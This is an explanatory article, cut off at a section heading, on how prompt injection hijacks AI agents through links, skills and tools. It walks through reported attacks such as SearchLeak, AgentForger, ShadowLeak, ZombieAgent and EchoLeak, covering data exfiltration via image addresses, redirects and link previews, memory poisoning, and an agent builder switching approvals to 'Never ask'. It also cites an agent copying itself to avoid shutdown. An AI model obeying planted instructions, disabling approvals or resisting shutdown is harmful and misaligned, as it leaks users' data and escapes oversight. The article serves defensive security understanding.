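# How obedient AI agents are exploited through links, skills and tool access

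## What makes an obedient agent exploitable?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool is any operation that the model can call through a program, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or paying an invoice. People use agents to sort email, write software and book travel, and most of these jobs require the agent to read text that its user did not write, such as web pages, messages from strangers and other people's files. An outsider who gets text in front of the agent can sometimes make it act on the outsider's behalf. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The text that makes the agent do this is a planted instruction, and an agent that carries it out is a hijacked agent.

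An exploited agent has no harmful aim of its own. It follows instructions, as its developers trained it to, and the harmful aim belongs to whoever wrote the planted text. Here, "without malicious intent" means only that the harmful action traces back to an outsider's instruction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrasting case, in which a cooking assistant copies itself to another server to avoid shutdown. That action originates with the agent itself, so the problem is misalignment rather than exploitation.

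Planted instructions can reach an agent through links, skills and MCP servers. An agent may open a link and read the page, or the link may open an AI assistant with a prompt already written into the address. A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. How much harm planted instructions can do depends on the agent's permissions, meaning everything it is technically able to read, change or send, whether or not its user asked for it.

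Outsiders are already trying this on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two investigations, by Google and the security vendor Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, excluding social media, and found both pranks and malicious attempts. The malicious attempts grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains. Google's figure measures growth in planted text, not how many agents obeyed it.

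### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Other agents follow much the same sequence:

1. A program takes the user's request and puts it into a prompt, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces output. The output is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and the values to use.
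3. If it is a tool call, the program executes it.
4. The program appends the result to the prompt.
5. The model processes the longer prompt and produces its next output, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer with no tool call in it.

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request and other code performs the operation. The model's output therefore affects the world only through ordinary software, which can refuse a call if its developers built it to.

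The prompt also grows with each step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and when the user sends another message, the prompt still includes the earlier messages and tool calls. The model reads all of this as a single stream of text, called the context window. A planted instruction that enters at the second tool call is still there at the tenth, unless the program has shortened the history.

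### Why the model has no reliable marker for instructions

Developers label the parts of the stream. Bolin lists four roles that a message in the initial prompt can have, in decreasing order of weight: system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results are also labeled, though the conventions differ. Anthropic's interface returns them to the model in a marked block inside a user message. But these labels are just more input, and nothing in the design of a standard model forces it to treat the text after one label as a command and the text after another only as material.

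*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) locates the gap at the model's first layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a conventional model, the word "delete" has the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger put it on a web page. The model has to use context to tell the two cases apart, which it learns to do imperfectly during training.

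The role a model internally assigns to text seems to depend heavily on how the text sounds. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to detect the label from the model's internal activations. They then applied the classifier to real user messages relabelled as tool output. Across four open models, and despite the new label, the classifier gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text and at most 20 percent of being tool output.

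The same measure predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the planted command succeeded 2 percent of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70 percent when it registered most strongly. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Many attempts also fail despite the missing marker. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, most models obeyed an ordinary planted command in 0 to 2 percent of cases, while one small open model obeyed in 26 percent. Training accounts for some of that resistance.

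Zverev and colleagues tried to build the marker into the model by applying a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that counts as data, so that "delete" in an email and "delete" in a request enter the model as different numbers. Averaged over the small models they tested, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instruction) fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. The method also requires the surrounding software to identify in advance which text is data. An email client can do this, but a general assistant often cannot, because its user may paste in a document and ask it to follow the steps.

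### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with an older attack on databases. Attacks are now usually classified by who supplies the injected text. In direct prompt injection, the user types it, as when a customer tries to talk a company's chatbot out of its confidentiality rules. In indirect prompt injection, it arrives in content that the agent fetches or somebody sends it, and the user is the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that can read email, look up private data and send messages, as many products now on sale can.

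A command in outside content is not enough to make an attack. A recipe tells its reader to bake something at a certain temperature, and a cooking assistant ought to comply. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection by two conditions that must hold together. Let *x* be an input containing an instruction that led the agent to take action *a*, let *s* be a source of that input, and let *o* be the objective the user authorised. An injection has occurred when

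*s* ∉ *S*<sub>auth</sub> and *H*(*a*, *o*) = 0,

where *S*<sub>auth</sub> is the set of authenticated sources and *H* is a function that equals 1 if the action serves the objective, given the steps taken so far, and 0 if it does not. The recipe meets the first condition and fails the second. An email that gets a summarising agent to forward customer records meets both.

Nobody can compute this definition exactly. Siu and colleagues call *H* an oracle, meaning that it specifies what a defence would need to know, and they don't claim that a perfect version exists. The definition still explains why filters that search for suspicious wording struggle, since the same sentence can be a legitimate step in one task and an attack in another.

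The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and a careless website might paste a visitor's form entry straight into a query. If the entry contained SQL, the database could then execute it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the entry can never run as a command.

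David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads people. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a continuation of everything it has been given. Defences that mark or prioritise instructions try to add a distinction that the model itself does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that designers should plan to limit its likelihood and impact. His claim concerns current models. The rotation experiment suggests that changes in architecture could reduce the problem, but gives no reason yet to expect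 them to eliminate it.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers a different comparison, from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

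The customer could not write to the billing file directly, but the compiler could, and it used its own authority to carry out the customer's request. Hardy traces the fault to a program that "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate. Checking file names would not have helped, because customers sometimes had good reason to write into other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would supply a capability for the output file, and the operators would supply one for the statistics file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have the compiler write to it.

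Much of this applies to AI agents. An agent with its user's authority over a mailbox or a payment account reads text from an outsider who lacks that authority, then uses the authority to do what the text says. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call with particular values is authorised. A payout to a stranger's account can therefore go through if the account number has the right format. Mellafe Zuvic is an independent researcher working alone who proposes his own control for the problem, and he tested no live service. The finding applies only to the toolkits' defaults, since developers can add such checks themselves.

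An agent differs from Hardy's compiler in what it is confused about. The compiler had separate code for the statistics and for the debugging output. Each piece of code served a known master and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which one. In an agent, a single model produces every tool call from a single stream of mixed text. *Silent Egress* (2026) says that the classic doubt is about which principal, or party, the deputy is acting for, while the doubt with an agent is about what its principal wanted. Capabilities alone do not resolve the agent's doubt, because an agent with a capability to send email still picks the recipient after reading everything in its context window, including hostile text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike a classical confused deputy, which designers can repair.

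The meaning of "confused deputy" also varies. Siu and colleagues use it only for cases where a legitimate user gets an agent to fetch something the user isn't allowed to see, such as an employee asking for everyone's salaries. David C and Mellafe Zuvic also include outsiders who never log in, and this broader usage is the one that fits planted instructions.

### Three ingredients of data theft

Exfiltration means moving private data to a destination its owner did not choose. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together make it possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Each is ordinary, and an agent can easily end up with all three. Willison gives the example of a single MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read private code repositories, read public issues that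 anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. Users can also create this combination by installing tools from several suppliers, even if no single supplier provides all three capabilities.

Suppose an assistant has tools for reading messages, searching the mailbox and sending mail, and its user asks for a summary of the morning's email. One of the twelve new messages is from a stranger and includes instructions for AI assistants to find the user's latest tax return and forward it.

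1. The program builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Nothing hostile is present.
2. The model requests the new messages. This is the right thing to do.
3. The program fetches all twelve and appends them. The user's request and the stranger's passage now stand in the same context window.
4. The model produces its next output. It may write the summary, perhaps with a remark about the odd message. Or it may request a search for the tax return. Models do not respond identically every time, so the same email can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday.
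5. If the model requests the search, the program runs it and appends the document. The tool exists and the query is well formed.
6. The model requests an email to the stranger with the document attached, and the program sends it from the user's own account.
7. The model summarises the other eleven messages. The user gets the summary and may notice nothing.

If the assistant cannot send anything, the first five steps can still happen, but the tax return has nowhere to go. At worst, it appears in a summary that only its owner reads. But it is hard to find every way for data to get out. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click. He has collected well over a dozen reported cases in commercial products since April 2023, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took, which left the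 model as obedient as before.

If the assistant instead works on a public enquiries mailbox with nothing confidential in it, an attacker who hijacks it finds nothing worth stealing but can still use it to send mail in the organisation's name.

Keeping out untrusted content is the only change that prevents the hijacking itself, because the stranger's text never reaches the model. It is also the least practical change for an inbox, since part of an inbox's purpose is to receive mail from strangers. Admitting only familiar senders helps less than one might hope, because an attacker's message can look familiar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, from October 2026, describes a real campaign analysed by the security vendor Barracuda. The sample message looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and carried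 a trusted spam score. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Theft requires all three ingredients, but planted instructions can do other damage with fewer. An agent that can delete files can be made to destroy them even if it can't send data out. A summarising assistant can also contribute to a fraudulent payment. In one of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusts the summary can then make the transfer, so the assistant doesn't need the power to pay anyone. Forcepoint, as quoted by Help Net Security, considers an AI that can only summarise low-risk, and it is less risky than one that can make payments.

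## How can a link give instructions to an agent?

A web address can carry text as well as a destination. When someone searches from a browser's address bar, the browser opens an address with the search words at the end, in a slot called a parameter. AI assistants use the same convention, so a bookmark or website button can open an assistant with a question already filled in. An address that does this is a prefilled-prompt link. Microsoft says in a February 2026 study of these links that most major assistants accept prompts this way.

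The attacker writes only the parameter at the end of the link. The rest is the assistant's real address on its maker's own domain, so a filter that looks for suspicious domains won't flag it. If the person who clicks is already logged in, the assistant opens in their account, with their saved memories and connected apps.

The prompt then appears in the context window where the user's own words belong. This makes the attack hard to classify as direct or indirect, because the user is the victim, as in indirect injection, but the text arrives as a user message, as in direct injection. It also gets around any defence that separates the user's text from outside text. For example, the rotation that Zverev and colleagues tested would not help, because the software has labelled an outsider's text as the user's request, so even a model that respected role labels perfectly would obey it.

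### Filling the box or pressing Enter

Some products put the link's prompt in the input box and wait for the user to send it. Others also send it, so the user only has to click the link. In April 2025, researchers found that ChatGPT's website filled in the prompt and sent it, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). The prompt could be a complete command, such as an instruction to save something in memory, or an innocent-looking request to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, which contained the rest of the instructions.

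Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, that let a link run a prompt as soon as the page loaded. The ordinary parameter in the link's address only filled the prompt box, but adding an undocumented one made the prompt run automatically. Researchers at Varonis, a company that sells data-security products, learned of the undocumented parameter from Copilot. They kept asking why a prompt could not run by itself, and one of the refusals included the parameter's name and an account of the protections that supposedly disabled it. They built the link as described, and it worked.

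### SearchLeak, a chain of three weaknesses

Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise has a search page that answers questions from an employee's email, calendar and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) showed how an attacker could steal this data if the employee clicked one link. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-42824. Copilot's search could not reach the internet, so it seemed to lack the third of Willison's ingredients, a way to communicate externally. The researchers found one in how the browser and another Microsoft service behaved.

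1. **The search parameter worked as a prompt.** The page passed the text in the address to Copilot, which treated it as instructions and not only as search words. The researchers' text had Copilot find an email and write its title into the address of an image.
2. **A safeguard acted too late.** Copilot's answer now contained the code for displaying an image. Microsoft had anticipated dangerous code in answers, and its software wrapped each finished answer so that the browser would show any code as plain text. But the answer appeared on the page piece by piece while Copilot was still producing it. During that interval the browser treated the code as real and requested the image.
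3. **An approved site passed the request on.** The page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft's search engine Bing was. Bing has an image-search feature that fetches a picture from whatever address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, Bing contacted the attacker's server, and the address in that last request contained the email's title.

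The attack depended on each weakness. If the page had treated the parameter only as search words, the attacker could not have put image code into Copilot's answer. If the wrapping had applied from the first word, the code would have appeared as harmless text. If Bing had not fetched addresses on request, the browser would have blocked the request to the attacker's server, and the title would have stayed on the victim's screen.

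The late safeguard is a race condition, and the forwarding by Bing is a server-side request forgery. Both types of bug long predate language models. The prompt in the link provided access to the mailbox, because Copilot searches with all of its user's permissions. Neither bug gives that access by itself. An instruction planted in an email might also have worked, since Copilot reads email too, but the researchers demonstrated only the link.

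In the demonstration, the stolen title contained a security code. Varonis says the attack could also have reached meeting notes and files indexed from SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services. The victim would have seen Copilot working for a moment and perhaps an odd answer. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. The Next Web notes that it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, because the victim has to click a link. Lowering the score for that is fair in principle, but it is easier to get someone to click a link to a real Microsoft address than most other links.

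### The same entry point in other products

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), first published in January, described a forerunner of SearchLeak in which a link to Copilot Personal contained a prompt that ran as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Copilot's safeguard against sending private details to outside addresses covered only the initial web request, so the same request got through when repeated. The attacker's server could also answer each request with a new instruction, so little of what the attacker would eventually take could be inferred from the prompt in the link. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab.

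Microsoft patched Reprompt, which did not affect the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. By June, the same researchers had found a parameter in the enterprise search page that runs prompts, and they write that this surprised them.

CoSnitch again targeted the consumer version of Copilot. Once the prompt ran, Copilot could search connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive, then send what it found to the attacker by requesting a web page whose address contained the data. In one test, it retrieved the text of an email containing a password. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped its patches on 18 August 2026. The company has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it. The United Nations University (UNU) gives CoSnitch a severity score of 8.8, well above SearchLeak's, although both attacks start with a single click.

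Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) found the pattern at another vendor, Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira and the document tool Confluence. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, can also search connected services from Microsoft, Google and Slack. A link could place a prompt directly in Rovo's chat. The link did not have to name the victim's organisation, because Atlassian's site filled in the user's default one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* notes that no warning appeared and nothing marked the session as having started from an outside link.

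Rovo also had a research tool that could browse the open web over several steps without supervision. The researchers used it to send internal data out, and usually needed only one link to do so. SecurityWeek lists three demonstrations, which extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

All four cases come from one company, which has a commercial interest in the danger because it sells products that address it. The vendors' patches are good evidence that the flaws were real, but not of how often criminals use such links. None of the four reports documents a victim.

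### AgentForger, a link that built an agent

The attacks described so far misused an existing assistant. In June 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported a link that created a new agent under the victim's account. The lab published the flaw in July under the name AgentForger.

The target was Workspace Agents, an OpenAI product for organisations. An employee tells a builder, itself an AI assistant, what agent they want, and the builder sets it up. The employee normally chooses a template, connects tools, decides which actions need approval, tests the result and publishes it. A published agent can work on a schedule across email, chat and file storage.

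The builder's page took a template and an opening prompt from the URL and submitted the prompt without waiting for the user. The attack worked only if the victim was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one app, such as Outlook or Slack. Because the app was already connected, no new consent screen appeared.

The researchers did not disguise their prompt. It was a direct list of jobs, and the builder worked through it much as it would have for its user:

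1. It created an agent from a "chief of staff" template and attached the apps that the victim had already connected.
2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook. Actions such as sending mail normally require the user's consent each time, under a setting called "Always ask". The builder switched this to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and gave it a set of hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes.
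4. It started the agent in preview mode. Despite the name, a preview was a real run on the victim's real accounts, and the approval requirement was already off.

On each run, the agent searched the victim's inbox for messages from the attacker that were marked as tasks, carried out the tasks and emailed back the results. The attacker could therefore send new orders by email without needing the victim to click again or keep a browser tab open.

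Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes what the agent then did in the researchers' test. Given one task by email, it mapped the organisation's people, roles, projects and regular meetings. Given another, it found a document about an acquisition, a board presentation that mentioned planned job cuts, and an export of employees' contact and pay details. It also found a password in Slack messages, and used the victim's Teams account to ask colleagues to log in at an address that led to a fake Microsoft page.

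In SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury calls the result "a forged insider". The phrase describes the agent's access well but its motives less well, because every harmful step traces back to the attacker's list or a later email.

Zenity Labs blames two design choices. The builder ran text from an address as a command without asking the user to confirm it, and it let the same text change security settings, including approvals and schedules. Zenity Labs compares the first to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a hostile page or link makes a logged-in person's browser send a request the person never intended, such as a change of password. That kind of request performs one action, but AgentForger's produced a program that kept performing actions. Letting a prompt change approvals made this worse, because whoever wrote the prompt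 could also change the settings that were supposed to stop an unwanted email.

The researchers reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that OpenAI fixed it by removing the affected parameter. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* states that any organisation using Workspace Agents with connected apps was exposed until the fix. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, nobody detected any abuse.

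### Memories planted by a button

Ordinary companies already use prefilled-prompt links to promote themselves, a milder aim than theft. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page. Microsoft found that some of these buttons add a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

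The technique relies on memory, a feature that stores facts and preferences and supplies them to the assistant in later conversations. A saved note that a certain website is the best authority on cryptocurrency looks the same to the assistant as a useful note that the user prefers short answers, because the assistant has no record that a marketing department wrote it. The user gets the summary they wanted and may never learn that the note was saved.

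Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over a 60-day period and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made code package and website plugins. The makers advertise these tools as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site more often.

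This is good evidence of attempts, because it comes from real traffic and the spread across industries makes a single marketer an unlikely explanation. But the figure of 50 counts different wordings, not how many people received or clicked the links or how many assistants saved the note. Since the count came from email, it may also miss buttons that exist only on websites. No other organisation appears to have repeated the count.

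The effects are much less certain. In Microsoft's example, an invented website ends up in an assistant's saved memories, so the technique can work. But Microsoft also says that the technique's effectiveness varies between platforms and has changed over time. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Its account of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, says these buttons don't retrain the model or guarantee that an assistant will cite the site. A button can only influence the assistant of the person who clicked it.

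Laboratory tests show that a planted memory can affect an assistant's behavior once the assistant has saved it. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested four configurations of agents with persistent memory. On average across the four, agents adopted the planted target in about 56 percent of eligible cases while still completing their task and showing no anomaly that the evaluation detected. Adoption was higher when the planted rule was relevant to the task, and lower, but not zero, when other cues suggested that the rule did not apply. The benchmark did not test "Summarize with AI" buttons, so it cannot supply the missing figure for them.

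A planted memory can also make an assistant give false security information. CoSnitch included a separate way to plant memories in Copilot, through hidden text on a page that the user asked it to summarise. In one example, Varonis used a planted memory to make Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as posing no risk. The memory had no expiry date and survived a password change, which is usually one of a company's first steps after a break-in. The user could remove it only by finding and deleting it in the settings.

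### How well the fixes work

Removing the parameter is the most reliable way to fix a particular page, because the attacker's text no longer reaches the model by that route. OpenAI did this for AgentForger in only four days. The loss is small if few people use the feature, but larger for a search page, where opening an address that contains a query is one of the main uses.

Each removal fixes only one parameter in one product. In 2025 OpenAI dealt with links that submitted prompts on ChatGPT's main page, but in 2026 the agent builder also submitted prompts from links. CoSnitch's undocumented parameter still worked even though Copilot's replies described it as disabled. Removing a parameter also does not block instructions that reach the agent by other routes. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak from Rovo in which the instructions were planted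 in content and the victim did not have to click anything.

A vendor can instead keep the parameter and restrict who may trigger it, though this is easy to get wrong. OpenAI tried it after Tenable reported the flaw on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that a fix had reached all users, but a week later the researchers found that the problem persisted. On 11 July, OpenAI said it had added protections based on a label that browsers attach to a request, showing whether it came from the same site or a different one. This is a standard defence against cross-site request forgery and should stop a link on a stranger's page from submitting a prompt. The advisory does not mention a retest.

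Requiring confirmation before a prompt runs would have prevented every attack described here from working with a single click. The link would fill in the prompt box, but nothing would run until the user pressed Enter. The protection depends on users reading the prompt and being able to recognize the attack from it. Someone who has just clicked "Summarize with AI" wants the summary and may well press Enter, even if the prompt ends with a request to remember the company. With Reprompt, even a careful reader would have learned little from the prompt, because later instructions came from the attacker's server.

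People also learn to approve things by habit. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) quotes security researcher Gal Weizman on the prompt that asks software developers whether they trust a project folder. He says the tools are unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He was discussing a different prompt, but people would probably also approve a confirmation by habit if it appeared on every prefilled link. A more informative confirmation would label the text as coming from an outside link and set apart any request to save a memory or send data. Rovo had no such label when the researchers tested it.

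Barring prompts from changing security settings addresses the other design choice behind AgentForger. The software that executes the builder's tool calls can refuse to change these settings, so that only the user can, by hand, on a settings page. This protection works even if the model notices nothing suspicious. If OpenAI had built it in, the link could still have created an agent that read the victim's files, but the agent's first attempt to email the results would have triggered an approval request that the victim had no reason to expect. Schedules need the same protection, because a schedule gave the attacker continuing access after a single click.

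Published accounts of OpenAI's fix mention only the removed parameter, so it is unclear whether a prompt that reaches the builder another way can still turn approvals off. Blocking settings changes would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attack only needed Copilot to read the mailbox and display an answer, which it already had permission to do.

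## How can a link carry private data out?

When a browser opens a web address, it sends the server the page's path and any parameters, and websites commonly log both. To send data to an attacker's website, a program therefore only has to request an address on that site with the data written into it. The page does not have to exist, because the server can log a request that it answers with an error.

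SearchLeak sent out an email's title this way, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) lists email addresses and document titles as other data that can leak. So an assistant that can only read the web can still send data out, and its on-screen answer may look normal.

### Images, pages and previews

Chat assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that can include an image by giving its address. The user's browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer, without a click. In April 2023, Willison (2023) drew attention to Roman Samoilenko's demonstration of this against ChatGPT with a one-pixel image. Images in emails can be used the same way. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such an email, its images loaded,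 and their addresses could contain working download links for the user's files.

An agent can also open a page itself with a browsing tool. In a cloud service such as ChatGPT, the request comes from the vendor's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's network can't block it.

The third trigger is the link preview. Apps such as Slack and Telegram show a title and thumbnail for links in messages, and they fetch these with the same kind of request as a click. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes an attack on agents that people talk to through such apps. A planted instruction gets the agent to put a link containing private data in its reply, and the app leaks the data when it requests the link to build the preview. Without previews, the user would normally have to click the link before anything leaked. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent often used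 through messaging apps, was exposed to this attack in its default Telegram configuration.

One line in OpenClaw's settings turns the previews off. Slack has a similar option for programs that post messages, which Willison (2024) mentioned when he warned of the same leak. But the chat app has to offer such an option, and the agent's developer has to know about it. PromptArmor would like chat apps to let people disable previews in particular chats or channels, so that they could turn previews off for conversations with an agent and keep them on for those with colleagues.

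A safeguard on one of these triggers does nothing about the other two, and OpenAI's early repairs to ChatGPT had this weakness.

### Attack and repair in ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image leak to OpenAI in early April 2023. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft restricted image loading in May. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time, and by Rehberger's account it showed little interest in fixing the leak.

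OpenAI added its first check in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web page now used an OpenAI service to check whether the address was safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that Rehberger could still leak data on the first day. He made 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them still loaded, so he could leak a short word by having ChatGPT display one image per letter. He couldn't work out why the check approved the address for "a" and rejected the one for "d". The iPhone app did not have the check.

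OpenAI did not publish the criteria, so outsiders had to infer them. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* describes a rule that let ChatGPT load an image or open a page only if its address had already appeared in the conversation. Such a rule stops a model from putting a secret into a new address, but it protects less against an attacker who supplies all the necessary addresses in advance.

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by Radware, a company that sells security products, describes a leak that bypassed the image check. The leak affected Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends several minutes reading websites and, if the user connects them, sources such as a Gmail inbox. The attacker sends an email with instructions in text too small or too pale for a person to notice. Later, the user asks for research on the day's emails. In the demonstration, the agent read the attacker's email and a genuine one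 from the HR department, took an employee's name and home address from the genuine one, and opened a link to the researchers' server with those details in the URL.

ChatGPT displayed no image, so the image check never ran. Radware found no comparable restriction on which pages the agent could open. The employer could not see the request, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and made the request from there.

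The agent refused the researchers' earliest instructions, and a simple version of the attack worked about half the time. The final version succeeded in every repeated test, although Radware does not say how many tests it ran. In that version, the model first encoded the personal details, so the software handling the request no longer recognised them as personal data. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

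OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it found them, even when it was told to add something. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researcher Zvika Babo got around this rule with the letter-by-letter method. The attacker's email contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space, and ChatGPT spelled out the secret by opening the addresses one after another, unaltered. To keep the letters in order, Babo supplied a separate set of addresses for each position, which makes 360 addresses for a block of ten letters or digits.

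Babo also made the attack persist. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by disabling ChatGPT's memory in any chat that had already used a connected app, and by blocking ChatGPT from opening attackers' addresses stored in memory. But ChatGPT could still read memory first and then use a connected app in the same chat. If the user shared a file from the attacker, ChatGPT saved a rule to look up a particular email before every reply and follow its instructions. The addresses were in the email, so the block on addresses from memory did not apply.

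Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI restricted links that came from emails, except those whose addresses appear in a well-known public index.

### Why lists of trusted sites fail

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a simpler rule that lets agents open only well-known sites. First, many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a request can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. Second, a strict list blocks a lot of ordinary browsing, and users would see frequent warnings about harmless pages and learn to click through them.

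A third problem is that trusted sites are often shared by many people. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger shows that ChatGPT's own image check approved a Microsoft domain where any customer can rent storage and read its access logs. He rented some, and a planted instruction then sent a user's recent chat history there. He had reported this and other gaps in October 2024, and some were still open when he published the demonstration in 2025.

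Willison has collected similar cases from other products. The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain, where an attacker's Google Form would save any data in the address. The default list of allowed sites in Google's programming tool Antigravity included one made for logging incoming requests. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list, and researchers registered it.

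EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, also got past a list of this kind. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the attack, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*. It was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or even the attacker's email. They only had to ask Copilot a work question that led it to retrieve that email along with other material.

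The attack had to get past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but this email read like an ordinary business request to a human colleague. Copilot's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed links written in a less common Markdown format. The user would still have had to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead. The browser's list of permitted image domains did not include the attacker's, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server. Bing did the same in SearchLeak a year later.

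Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak is the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system is hard to defend, because Rehberger had taken a user's conversation from ChatGPT in a live demonstration in December 2023. That user had consented, but EchoLeak had no known victims either.

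### A rule about exact addresses

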